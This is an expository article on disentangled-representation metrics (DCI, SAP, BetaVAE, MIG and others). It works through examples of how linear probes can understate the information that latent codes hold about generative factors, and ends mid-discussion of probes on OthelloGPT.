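# Do Linear Probes Misjudge What Latent Codes Contain About Generative Factors?

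## Generative factors, latent codes and the doubt about linear probes

Representation learning is the part of machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a list of numbers that other models can use more easily. Researchers often judge such a list by training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to predict known facts about the data from it. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of the numbers, so its score depends both on whether the list contains the information and on whether a weighted sum can extract it. In a disentangled representation, each number should stand for a single property of the scene. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) suggested that the apparent usefulness of such representations might come from the linear models used in the measurements.

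### Factors and codes

To check whether a representation captures the factors that generated its data, researchers need data whose factors they know, such as the MPI3D image collection. To make it, Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed, evenly lit box in which a robotic arm holds up a 3D-printed object in front of three cameras. Seven properties vary from image to image: the object's colour (six values), shape (six) and size (two), the camera's height (three), the background colour (three), and the angles of the arm's two joints (forty steps each). The team recorded every combination, which makes 6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 images. Because every combination occurs equally often, the properties are statistically independent, so a probe cannot use the object's colour, for example, to predict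 its shape.

The seven properties are the generative factors of the data. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses z for the list of factor values and x = g(z) for the resulting observation. Here g is a physical process involving the arm and the camera; in a synthetic dataset, it is a graphics program. An encoder r maps each image to a latent code c = r(x), a vector whose entries are the code dimensions. The number of dimensions can differ from the number of factors, and a dimension need not match any single factor.

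Many of the encoders in this literature belong to variational autoencoders (VAEs). A VAE has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, which are trained together. The encoder turns each image into a probability distribution over short vectors, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a vector drawn from that distribution. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises distributions that differ from a fixed, simple one, usually a standard Gaussian. Researchers usually take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the code, as Locatello and colleagues did with ten-dimensional codes throughout their study.

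Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed judging a code by three properties. Disentanglement is the degree to which each code dimension carries only one factor. Completeness is the degree to which each factor sits in only one code dimension. Informativeness is how well a probe can predict the factors from the code.

A code can have disentanglement or completeness without the other. If one dimension varies with both the object's colour and its size, and no other dimension varies with either, the code is complete for colour and size but poorly disentangled. If two dimensions both vary with the angle of the arm's base and with nothing else, they are perfectly disentangled, but the code is incomplete for that angle.

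### Why probes are usually linear

A probe is a function f that estimates the factors from a code, ẑ = f(c). The researcher encodes a set of images, fits f to some of the codes with the true factor values as targets, and measures its errors on the rest. For a joint angle, the score is commonly R², the share of the angle's variance that the prediction explains. For object shape, it is the share of correct classifications.

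The encoder stays frozen while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and insisted that they never influence the model. If the probe's errors were backpropagated into the encoder, the code would change to suit the probe, and the score would describe the changed code instead of the original.

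The plainest reason for keeping the probe linear is that linear probes are easier to train. Alain and Bengio note that fitting a linear classifier with the usual loss is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum. Two laboratories that fit the same kind of linear probe to the same codes should get nearly the same score. Larger probes also need more training data, which slows the diagnosis, according to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022).

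Linear probes also make different codes comparable. Suppose one encoder's code is a rotated, stretched and shifted copy of another's, c′ = Mc + b, where M is an invertible matrix. Any weighted sum of the entries of c equals some weighted sum of the entries of c′ plus a constant, so the best linear probe does equally well on both. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, turned this stability into a principle for choosing probes. They proved that a finite-dimensional linear space of continuous probe functions has it only if the space consists of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. The theorem gives a reason to avoid arbitrary nonlinear probes, but quadratic probes are as stable as linear ones. Plain linear regression has this stability, but the lasso, a variant that penalises large weights and that Eastwood and Williams used, can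 score differently after a rotation.

The strongest reason for using linear probes is the concern that a powerful probe will learn the task itself, so that a high score reflects the probe more than the code. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of probing in language research, describes a test that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. They replaced the true labels with random ones, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. Linear probes tended to show a large difference and nonlinear probes a small one. The control suits properties of single words, where a probe can memorise a label for each word, so the finding applies to ten-number image codes only by analogy. The concern still guides practice. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) cites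 it as the theoretical reason for using linear probes, and adds that nonlinear ones raised accuracy without changing the study's conclusions.

Belinkov also reports an opposing view from Pimentel and colleagues, who hold that the best estimate of how much information a representation contains requires the most complex probe available. The disagreement is partly about what a probe is for. Hewitt and Liang wanted to keep the probe's own learning out of the score, whereas Pimentel and colleagues wanted to miss as little of the information as possible.

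### Information present and information linearly readable

Mutual information is the standard measure of how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. It is zero when the two are independent. Object shape in MPI3D has six equally likely values, so a code can hold at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of information about it. A code reaches this maximum when it determines the shape with certainty.

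An invertible change to the code, meaning one that can be undone exactly, does not alter the code's mutual information with a factor. Suppose a factor has four equally likely values, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a one-dimensional code equals the factor. The code holds 2 bits about the factor, and a linear probe predicts it perfectly, with R² = 1. If the code's values 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 4, 1 and 3, the code still holds 2 bits, because anyone with the list of replacements can recover the factor without error. But the correlation between factor and code is now zero, so the best linear probe predicts the average, 2.5, every time, and its R² is 0. A small decision tree, which sorts codes by a few thresholds, would recover the factor completely.

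Mutual information depends only on how often values occur together, while a weighted sum depends on the numerical values themselves. Mutual information between continuous variables is also unchanged by smooth invertible maps, but *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) shows that such maps can change how well a linear classifier performs. The researchers passed the upper halves of images of handwritten digits through neural network encoders that are invertible by construction. A linear classifier identified about 85% of the digits correctly from the raw pixels. Training an encoder with one objective raised this accuracy, and training another with the same architecture to make the classifier's task as hard as possible lowered it below the raw-pixel baseline, although neither encoder gained or lost any information about the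 image. The researchers also point out that a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed bit stream of a lossless format such as PNG than on the pixels.

Linear probes can score higher while the information in a representation falls or stays the same. Each layer of an ordinary image classifier works only from the output of earlier layers, so no layer can hold more information about the correct label than the input does. Yet Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes on ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. The probes improved because the network had put information already in the input into a form that a weighted sum could use.

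Eastwood and Williams recognised the limitation when they defined informativeness. They wrote that linear regressors can extract only information that is "explicitly represented", so the score depends on the probe's capacity, meaning how complicated a function it can represent. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim the score is used to support. Linear informativeness is the right measure if the code will later feed a linear classifier, but a low linear score is weak evidence that the encoder has discarded the object's shape.

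A high linear probe score can also mislead. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can also predict the factors well from a sufficiently large set of random, untrained features. A high score therefore shows that a weighted sum of the code's features can predict the factors, but it doesn't show whether the factors account for much of the code's variation.

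These questions also matter well beyond disentanglement. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 612 papers up to December 2025 that refer by name to the hypothesis that neural networks represent features as directions in the space of their internal activity. Only 16 of them had appeared by the end of 2023. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including probes. Meanwhile, researchers still evaluate disentangled codes with older methods. *LatentVerse* (2026), a framework for analysing representations that combine several kinds of data, still reports the three scores from 2018, and *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* (2026) uses a probe's performance as a proxy for how much information a code contains.

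### The doubt of 2020

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets and compared the metrics researchers use to score disentanglement. On some of the datasets, models trained on higher-scoring codes did better at a later task. Locatello and colleagues describe informativeness as how well information about the factors is "accessible in the latent representations with linear models". They leave open whether the link between higher scores and better performance on later tasks is real or merely "an artifact of the linear model" that some metrics use to match code dimensions to factors.

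The passage makes two separate points, one of which concerns the definition of informativeness. Eastwood and Williams had left the choice of probe open and used both the lasso, which is linear, and random forests, which average many decision trees and are nonlinear. The 2020 wording makes the linear model part of the definition, so the relabelled code in the example above counts as uninformative even though it determines the factor exactly. Under the older definition, the code is fully informative and the linear probe has failed to show it.

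The other point is a suspicion that needs to be tested empirically. Several disentanglement metrics start with a factor-code matrix, a table of how strongly each code dimension is related to each factor, and reduce it to one number. Suppose a linear model fills in the table, and the downstream task is to predict the same factors with another linear model. A code that lets weighted sums recover the factors may then score well on both, and the two scores will be correlated even if keeping the factors apart has no benefit of its own.

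The doubt about linear probes cannot apply equally to every metric in the study. Locatello and colleagues filled in the matrix for Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score using gradient boosted trees (GBT), a nonlinear predictor built from many small decision trees. Another metric in the study used a linear classifier.

Testing the doubt therefore starts with listing which scores use a linear model, and at what step. It also matters how much a linear probe misses in codes that people actually train, and whether a code can have faults that don't affect its linear score. If a nonlinear predictor replaces the linear one, do the same codes still score highest, or does the new predictor introduce its own distortions? Can a score measure the amount of information in a code separately from the effort of extracting it? And do scores still correlate with downstream performance when neither the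 metric nor the downstream model is linear?

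## How informativeness is scored and which scores use a linear model

Eastwood and Williams proposed the disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) scores, which are all computed from one set of trained probes. Choosing a linear probe for informativeness also affects the other two scores, because they depend on how much importance that probe assigns to each code dimension.

### The DCI procedure

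Suppose the data have K factors and the code has L dimensions. The researcher scales every factor and every code dimension to mean zero and variance one, then trains K probes, one per factor. Probe fⱼ takes the whole code and predicts factor zⱼ. Its average error on held-out images is the informativeness score for that factor.

The researcher then checks which code dimensions the trained probes use. Eastwood and Williams did this for a lasso and a random forest. The lasso gives each dimension a weight, and they took the absolute size of the weight as the dimension's importance. The scaling matters here because a dimension with a very small spread would otherwise need a very large weight. A random forest has no weights, so they used the share of its trees' splits made on each dimension. They chose the strength of the lasso's penalty and the depth of the trees using separate validation images,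 so each score describes the best-predicting probe of its kind, whatever its capacity.

The importances form the factor-code matrix R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of code dimension cᵢ for predicting factor zⱼ. In *DCI-ES*, Eastwood and colleagues also divide each factor's column by its sum, so that every factor has the same total importance.

Disentanglement comes from the rows. Let Pᵢⱼ be the entries of row i divided by the row's sum. The score of dimension cᵢ is one minus the entropy of these proportions, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

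Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base K.

A dimension that matters for only one factor scores 1, and a dimension that matters equally for all factors scores 0. The overall score is D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where Dᵢ is dimension i's score and ρᵢ is row i's share of the total importance in R. Dimensions that no probe uses therefore don't affect the result.

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns. If Qᵢⱼ are the entries of column j divided by the column's sum, then

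Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base L,

and C is the plain average of the Cⱼ over the factors.

For a small example, take two factors, an object's brightness and its size, and a code with two dimensions. The lasso probe for brightness gives c₁ a weight of 0.9 and c₂ a weight of 0. The probe for size gives both a weight of 0.6. After each column is divided by its sum, R is:

| | Brightness | Size |
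|---|---|---|
| c₁ | 1 | 0.5 |
| c₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

The proportions in the first row are 2/3 and 1/3, with entropy 0.918, so D₁ = 0.082. All the importance in the second row is on size, so D₂ = 1. Since c₁ holds 1.5 of the total importance of 2, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and D = 0.75 × 0.082 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.31. Completeness is 1 for brightness, which is predicted from one dimension, and 0 for size, which is predicted from both equally, so C = 0.5.

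Informativeness is calculated from the probes' errors, not from the matrix. If the two probes have errors of 0.1 and 0.3, the 2018 version of I is their average, 0.2, and lower is better. Eastwood and colleagues subtract the error from one, which gives 0.8 and makes higher values better. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the metrics, uses a third scale, which for factors that range from 0 to 1 is one minus six times the mean squared error. The multiplier is six because the squared difference between two independent, uniformly random numbers in that range averages 1/6. On this scale, a probe that always guesses the average of a uniformly distributed factor scores 0.5, although its R² is 0. Informativeness scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same probe and the same scale.

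Because R contains only proportions, a code can get moderate D and C scores from probes that predict almost nothing. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this with a code of pure noise, and both scores came out above 0.3 with the lasso. The probes still learned a few small weights while the penalty pushed the others towards zero, and the entropy formulas give higher scores when the weights are uneven. A reader therefore needs the informativeness score to judge whether D and C are meaningful.

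### What Eastwood and Williams said about the linear version

Eastwood and Williams wrote that linear regressors extract only what is "explicitly represented". In their view, an encoder's ability to represent factors explicitly depends on its ability to disentangle them, so a linear informativeness score partly measures disentanglement. The overlap shrinks as the probe's capacity grows, and they expected it to disappear with unlimited capacity. The link between explicitness and disentanglement is only a tendency, since a linear probe can recover factors perfectly from a rotated code even when every dimension mixes several of them.

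Eastwood and Williams, who introduced the framework, rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five varying factors, two for its pose and three for its colour, and scored four ten-dimensional codes. For the code of a standard VAE, the average error was 0.37 with the lasso and 0.09 with the random forest, on a scale where always guessing a factor's mean gives an error of 1. For a single factor, those errors would correspond to R² values of about 0.86 and 0.99. Eastwood and Williams concluded that the forest's error was probably the better measure of informativeness, because it depends less on how explicitly the encoder represents the factors. The forest is a nonlinear probe, whereas Locatello and colleagues later described informativeness in terms of linear models.

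A perfect result also shows more about the code when the probe is linear, although an imperfect linear result is harder to interpret. Eastwood and colleagues considered codes that have as many dimensions as factors and score 1 on D, C and I. If the probe is linear, such a code must be the list of factors itself, apart from their order and signs. If the probe is nonlinear, and a dimension's importance is zero exactly when the probe ignores it, each code dimension need only be some invertible function of one factor.

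### Explicitness, SAP and the BetaVAE score

Karl Ridgeway and Michael Mozer proposed a score called explicitness in 2018. It treats each factor as a set of separate values and trains a logistic regression for each value to tell images with that value from all the others, using the whole code. For the seven factors of MPI3D, this makes 100 classifiers. Each classifier's score is the area under its ROC curve, which plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the classifier's threshold varies. This area equals the chance that the classifier ranks a random image with the value above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The final score is the average over all values and factors. Eastwood and colleagues point out that this is informativeness with a linear probe. They instead use the word explicitness for the effort it takes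 to read a factor.

Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan introduced the Separated Attribute Predictability (SAP) score, also in 2018. For each factor and each code dimension, a linear regression predicts the factor from that dimension alone, and its R², which here equals the squared correlation, goes into a factor-code matrix. A factor's score is the gap between its highest and second-highest entries, and SAP is the average gap across factors. If a factor's best dimension has an R² of 0.8 and the next has 0.3, the factor's score is 0.5.

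A large gap means one dimension predicts the factor much better than any other, so SAP mainly measures completeness. Carbonneau and colleagues illustrated this with codes that contain an exact copy of each dimension. SAP was 0, although the codes fully captured every factor and no dimension mixed two factors. A curved relation between factor and dimension, such as a high power, can also lower the score.

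The BetaVAE score, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017 together with a VAE variant called β-VAE, uses a linear classifier trained on differences between codes rather than on the codes themselves. The procedure picks one factor at random and draws pairs of images that share its value while the other factors vary. It takes the absolute difference between the two codes in each pair, dimension by dimension, and averages these differences over the batch. This average is one training example, labelled with the shared factor. After many such batches, the classifier is trained to predict the shared factor from the averaged differences, and its accuracy is the score.

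The classifier only has to identify which dimensions changed little, so this linear step does not require a factor to be linearly readable. In the relabelled code on which a linear probe scored 0, two images with the same factor value still have the same code value, so their difference is 0. But the score is too easy to satisfy. When Carbonneau and colleagues built codes in which every dimension mixed two factors equally, the BetaVAE score stayed at 1, because each factor still left a distinctive pair of dimensions with small differences.

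### Which scores fit a linear model

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score (2018) replaces the linear classifier with a majority vote. All images in a batch share the same value of one factor. For each batch, the procedure records the fixed factor and the code dimension whose variance within the batch is smallest relative to its variance over the whole dataset. It then assigns to each dimension the factor most often recorded with it. The score is the accuracy of these assignments on new batches.

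Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed the mutual information gap (MIG), which needs no predictor. It has the same form as SAP but uses mutual information in place of R². For each factor, it takes the highest mutual information with any one code dimension, subtracts the second highest, and divides by the factor's entropy. Suppose that one dimension holds the relabelled factor above and the others hold nothing about it. That dimension shares all 2 bits of the factor's entropy, so MIG is 1, whereas the original SAP gives 0. But MIG has to estimate mutual information from samples, usually by sorting values into bins, and Carbonneau and colleagues warn that the number of bins affects the estimate.

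Locatello and colleagues reimplemented these metrics for their 2020 study and released the code as disentanglement_lib, which other researchers have since used widely. They also included two scores that need no trained predictor. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score uses mutual information to check whether each dimension depends on only one factor. Suter and colleagues' Interventional Robustness Score (IRS) measures how far codes move when other factors change.

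| Metric | Predictor in the original paper | Predictor in disentanglement_lib | Linear step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCI | Lasso or random forest, on the whole code | Gradient boosted trees, on the whole code | Only with the lasso |
| Explicitness (Ridgeway and Mozer) | One-versus-rest logistic regression, on the whole code | Not part of the 2020 study | Yes |
| SAP | Linear regression on one dimension; a classifier for categorical factors | Linear support vector machine on one dimension | Yes, for continuous factors originally and for all factors in the library |
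| BetaVAE | Linear classifier on code differences | Logistic regression on code differences | Yes, but not on the codes |
| FactorVAE | Majority vote | Majority vote | No |
| MIG | None (mutual information) | None (mutual information with 20 bins) | No |
| Modularity | None (mutual information) | None (mutual information with 20 bins) | No |
| IRS | None (distances between codes) | None (distances between codes) | No |

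Of the seven disentanglement scores in the 2020 study, only SAP and the BetaVAE score involve fitting a linear model. If these linear models explain why higher scores correlate with better downstream performance, the correlation should be strongest for these two scores and weak or absent for the other five.

The library's version of DCI differs from the original in more than the predictor. Locatello and colleagues treated every factor as discrete and replaced regression with classification, because regression makes no sense for a factor like object shape. The change has a drawback for MPI3D's joint angles, because classification accuracy penalizes a guess that is one step off as much as one that is twenty steps off. They also kept the boosted trees' default settings, whereas Eastwood and Williams tuned each probe's capacity on validation data.

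Other versions of DCI measure importance differently. Carbonneau and colleagues also used a random forest, but with Gini importance instead of split counts. Eastwood and colleagues extended the method to neural network probes, which have no built-in importances, by estimating how much each code dimension contributes to prediction accuracy. Scores reported as "DCI disentanglement" in two papers can therefore measure different things, and the choice of predictor can change which model scores higher. SAP also varies. The library's version is linear for every factor, whereas Carbonneau and colleagues fit a decision tree when a factor is categorical.

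### Probes in studies of 2025 and 2026

Linear measures are the most common in neighbouring fields where researchers try to prove when a model can recover the true factors. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) searched major machine learning conferences from 2020 to 2025 for papers on causal representation learning (finding causally related factors) and nonlinear independent component analysis (recovering the separate sources behind mixed signals). Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), nine used R², two used DCI and none used MIG.

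R² in these papers usually comes from a linear probe on the whole code. MCC pairs each factor with one code dimension to maximize the correlations, then averages those correlations. With Pearson correlation, MCC detects only linear relations, as the original SAP does. With rank correlation, it also gives the maximum score to curved relations that always rise or always fall.

A practical argument for preferring linear R² is that chance correlations do not inflate it when it is computed on samples the probe has not seen. Joshi and colleagues scored random codes, which contain nothing about the factors. When the code had half as many dimensions as there were samples, MCC reached 0.83, because with so many dimensions, some dimension will correlate with each factor by chance. R² on unseen samples stayed near zero.

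Work on large pretrained models has begun to report results from both linear and nonlinear probes. In *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks*, Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025) measured informativeness by training linear single-layer probes and neural networks with two hidden layers to predict the average hue, saturation and brightness of photographs from the codes of a range of image models. The nonlinear probes did better throughout, though the relative performance of the models was broadly similar under both. The gap was largest for a vision transformer trained on labelled images, where the error differed by 13 points for hue, 20 for saturation and 36 for brightness. Plachouras and colleagues took this as a sign that the model encodes colour nonlinearly.

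*Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* adapts the same framework to models that split a recording into a timbre code, for the sound of the instruments, and a structure code, for features such as pitch and rhythm. The researchers used linear probes for every task except multi-pitch estimation, including recognising instruments, chords and single notes and estimating tempo. For multi-pitch estimation, which means listing all the notes that sound at each moment, they used a nonlinear probe, a two-layer network. For tasks about a whole clip, they first averaged the structure code over time, which can remove information before it reaches the probe.

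Scores on the note-level tasks were low. In multi-pitch estimation, the best model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed notes and false detections, was only 0.258. Since the models reconstruct audio well, the researchers suggest that the codes contain the notes in a form too complex for simple probes.

Their own results also support a simpler explanation for SS-VQ-VAE, which is that some of the information that the linear probe missed in the structure code was linearly readable from the timbre code. The probe recognised single notes with 40% accuracy from the structure code alone, and accuracy changed by about 32 percentage points when it received the timbre code as well. The researchers took this to mean that the timbre code contains substantial structural information. To find out how much of the rest the structure code contains in a complex form, they would have to run linear and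 nonlinear probes on the same task, as Plachouras and colleagues did.

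## Information that a linear probe misses

Nobody knows exactly how a trained model stores its factors, so a gap between its linear and nonlinear probe scores is hard to explain. When a code is defined by a formula, a reader can calculate the best possible linear score and compare it with what the code contains.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, define a code as fully informative if different settings of the factors always have different codes or, equivalently, if some function h, linear or not, recovers the factors from the code without error. A linear probe restricts h to weighted sums of the code's dimensions. All four codes below are fully informative, but at least one common linear probe does badly on each.

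### A curved scale

Let a factor z be uniform between −1 and 1, and let the code have one dimension, c = zᵏ, where k is an odd number. Taking the kth root of c recovers z exactly. Since z and c both average zero, the best linear probe's R² depends on three averages:

E[z²] = 1/3, E[c²] = 1/(2k + 1), E[zc] = 1/(k + 2).

R² is the squared correlation, so

R² = E[zc]² / (E[z²] E[c²]) = 3(2k + 1)/(k + 2)².

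The score is 1 for k = 1, 21/25 = 0.84 for k = 3, and 93/289 = 0.32 for k = 15. For large k it is close to 6/k, so it approaches zero as k grows, even though the code still determines the factor.

The linear probe has trouble because most of the codes are crowded together near zero. At k = 15, factor values between −0.8 and 0.8, which make up four-fifths of the data, all have codes between −0.035 and 0.035. The best line through the data, ẑ = 1.82c, predicts 0.06 when the factor is 0.8 and 1.82 when the factor is 1.

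Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, used this code as a counterexample to SAP, which measures how much better a factor's most predictive dimension predicts it than the second most predictive one does. They stored each of two independent factors as its own fifteenth power, drew 10,000 examples and obtained a SAP of 0.32. The formula gives the same value, because each dimension has an R² of 0.32 with its own factor and 0 with the other. The score is low even though the code keeps each factor entirely in a single dimension, which SAP is supposed to reward.

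Sepliarskaia and colleagues also argued that MIG, which uses mutual information instead, gives such invertible codes a high score. Their argument concerns the true mutual information, but a binned estimate can be much lower. With 20 bins of equal width, the number in Locatello and colleagues' library, 86% of the samples of z¹⁵ fall in the two middle bins, so the binned code has an entropy of only about 2.0 bits. A factor cut into 20 equal bins has an entropy of 4.3 bits, so the estimated MIG cannot exceed about 0.46.

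### An angle on a circle

Let θ be an angle drawn uniformly between −π and π, and let the code be the point c = (cos θ, sin θ) on the unit circle. The two coordinates together determine θ. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that this code is preferred to a single number in many applications, because a single number jumps when the angle completes a full turn.

The cosine is the same for θ and −θ, so it has no correlation with θ and the linear probe gives it no weight. For the sine, E[θ sin θ] = 1, the variance of sin θ is 1/2 and the variance of θ is π²/3. Therefore

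R² = 1 / (1/2 × π²/3) = 6/π² ≈ 0.61.

The best linear probe is θ̂ = 2 sin θ, which predicts 1 radian for both 30° and 150°, and nearly 0 for an angle just short of 180°.

Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code that stored four angles in this way. SAP was 0.6, as the calculation predicts. DCI informativeness was also 0.6 with the lasso, but 1.0 with a random forest.

Most of the shortfall arises because the angle covers a full turn. If the angle varies only between −π/2 and π/2, the same calculation gives R² = 96/π⁴, or 0.986. A linear probe would therefore recover almost all the variance in the angle of a robot joint that swings through half a turn, even if the encoder used the same sine and cosine code for it as for a joint that turns fully.

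### Two bits and three shapes

Suppose the factor is an object's size, which is either small or large, and the code consists of two bits, b₁ and b₂, whose four combinations are equally common. The object is large when exactly one of the bits is 1, so size is the exclusive-or of the bits, and knowing both bits determines it. But each bit is 1 for half of the large objects and half of the small ones, so neither bit is correlated with size.

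Linear regression therefore has an R² of 0. Logistic regression does no better, because its loss is lowest when both weights are zero, and it then assigns every object a probability of one half. A linear rule chosen to maximise accuracy could still reach 75% by classifying three of the four combinations correctly. Adding the product of the bits to the probe's inputs lets it predict the factor perfectly, because the factor equals b₁ + b₂ − 2b₁b₂.

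Linearity is only part of the difficulty here, because each bit on its own has zero mutual information with the factor. MIG is therefore 0 even when mutual information is estimated perfectly. Any metric that examines one code dimension at a time will miss information that exists only in a combination of dimensions.

Joshi and colleagues tested a continuous version of this case. One of ten factors was a function of two others, as voltage is the product of current and resistance. An encoder that dropped this factor and kept the other nine lost no information, because the dropped factor can be computed from the two it depends on. Yet R² and DCI disentanglement fell just as they did when the dropped factor was independent of the rest. None of the metrics in the study distinguished this harmless omission from a real loss of information.

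The fourth code places three shapes at −1, 0 and 1 on a single dimension. Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score uses a separate logistic regression for each shape. With any nonzero weight, the regression for the middle shape ranks it above one neighbour and below the other, and with a zero weight it ranks all three equally. Either way, the area under the ROC curve for the middle shape is 0.5, the same as guessing.

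Multinomial logistic regression, which fits all the classes together, separates the three shapes perfectly. It gives each shape a score that is linear in the code c and chooses the shape with the highest score. Such scores can pick out the shape whose position m is nearest to c. The squared distance is c² − 2mc + m², and c² is the same for every shape, so the nearest shape is the one with the largest value of 2mc − m², which is linear in c.

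Linear regression can also do well or badly on this code, depending on how the researcher numbers the shapes.

| Linear probe | Target | Score on the three-shape code |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Shapes numbered 1, 2, 3 along the dimension | R² = 1 |
| Linear regression | Shapes numbered 1, 3, 2 along the dimension | R² = 0.25 |
| One-versus-rest logistic regression | Middle shape against the others | Area under the curve = 0.5 |
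| One-versus-rest logistic regression | Average over the three shapes | Area under the curve = 0.83 |
| Multinomial logistic regression | All three shapes | Accuracy = 100% |

"Linear" can refer to several probes that miss different information, so a paper that reports "linear probe performance" needs to specify which one it used. One-versus-rest classification is sometimes the stronger choice. On the angle code, Carbonneau and colleagues obtained an explicitness score of 1.0 where the lasso reached 0.6. Classification worked because they had divided each angle into ten values, and a straight line can separate any one of ten points on a circle from the other nine.

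### Bending the relation gradually

Carbonneau and colleagues also tested how metrics respond as the relation between factor and code becomes more curved. They gave each factor z, uniform between 0 and 1, a code dimension of its own:

c = 1000^(0.25 − α) tan(ω(z − 0.5)) + 0.5, where ω = 2 arctan(1000^(α − 0.25)/2).

The choice of ω keeps c between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the relation is almost a straight line. At α = 1 it is nearly flat in the middle and very steep at both ends, so factor values from 0.1 to 0.9 map to codes between only 0.483 and 0.517. The curve rises throughout, so the code stays perfectly disentangled, complete and informative, and an ideal metric would stay at 1.

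SAP and lasso-based informativeness both fell as the relationship between code and factor became more nonlinear. The formula implies a linear R² of about 0.32 at α = 1, which happens to be nearly the same as the value for the fifteenth power. The same linear fit would score about 0.66 on Carbonneau and colleagues' informativeness scale, so the drop looks smaller there than in SAP.

The lasso's disentanglement and completeness scores remained accurate, which Carbonneau and colleagues attribute to the steadily rising curve. Because the factors are independent, the other factors' dimensions don't help the probe predict its own factor, so it puts nearly all its weight on the correct dimension. Its predictions are poor, but disentanglement and completeness depend only on how the weight is distributed. The scores can stay accurate in this way only if there is some correlation between a factor and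 its dimension. On the relabelled four-value code described earlier, the lasso would have found only chance correlations.

Many metrics that don't use a linear model also failed, because they sort values into bins of equal width. If ten such bins cover the code at α = 1, about 97% of the samples fall into the middle two. The binned code then has roughly 1.2 bits of entropy, compared with 3.3 bits for a factor with ten equally likely values, which lowers the estimated mutual information. Bins with equal numbers of samples would avoid this failure, since a rising curve preserves the order of the samples. In Carbonneau and colleagues' summary of 13 metrics, only DCI with a random forest handles nonlinear relations.

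Joshi and colleagues found a similar division when they blended a linear code with a nonlinear one. DCI disentanglement and the rank-correlation version of MCC hardly changed as the nonlinear part grew, while metrics based on mutual information performed poorly.

Measuring informativeness without a trained probe can introduce a different error. Zhang and Sugiyama tried this with a score that checks whether the encoder moves pairs of factor settings closer together. On a nonlinear but invertible code, their linear probes scored 0.79 for the largest error and 0.93 for the average error, where 1 is perfect, and they attributed the shortfall to the limits of linear models. The probe-free score also fell short, at 0.65 for the worst pair and 0.95 on average. On a code that only shrank the factors, the linear probes were perfect, but the probe-free score was 0.18 for the worst pair and 0.49 on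 average because it is sensitive to scale.

### How the researcher writes the factor

In the angle example, the code varies smoothly around the whole circle, but the label θ jumps from π to −π where the circle closes. If the researcher trains the linear probe to predict sin θ and cos θ instead of θ, it only has to copy the two code dimensions, and R² is 1 for both targets. The code is the same in both cases, so the 39% of the variance in θ that the probe missed is due to how the angle is labelled as much as to the code.

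Estimating an angle through its sine and cosine is standard practice in the statistics of directions. *Nonparametric regression for a circular response with error-in-covariate* (2025) estimates the averages of the sine and the cosine separately, then recovers the angle with a two-argument arctangent. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama adds cyclic quantities, uses circular probes that work in the same way. They reduce the model's activity to five dimensions, then fit one weighted sum of those dimensions to sin(2πs/T) and another to cos(2πs/T), where s is the result of the addition and T is the length of the cycle, such as 12 for months.

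Changing the targets can also lower a score. A linear probe can predict θ perfectly from a code that stores it as a single number, but its R² is 0.61 for sin θ and 0 for cos θ. Codes tend to score higher when they represent the factor in the same form as the target, so a comparison between encoders can depend on which form the researcher chose.

Linear probes can miss much of the information in a trained network, as research on the board game Othello shows. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from the sequence of earlier moves, without telling it that there was a board. They then used probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes did poorly. The probes that succeeded were 64 two-layer networks, one for each square, according to *Revisiting the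 Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

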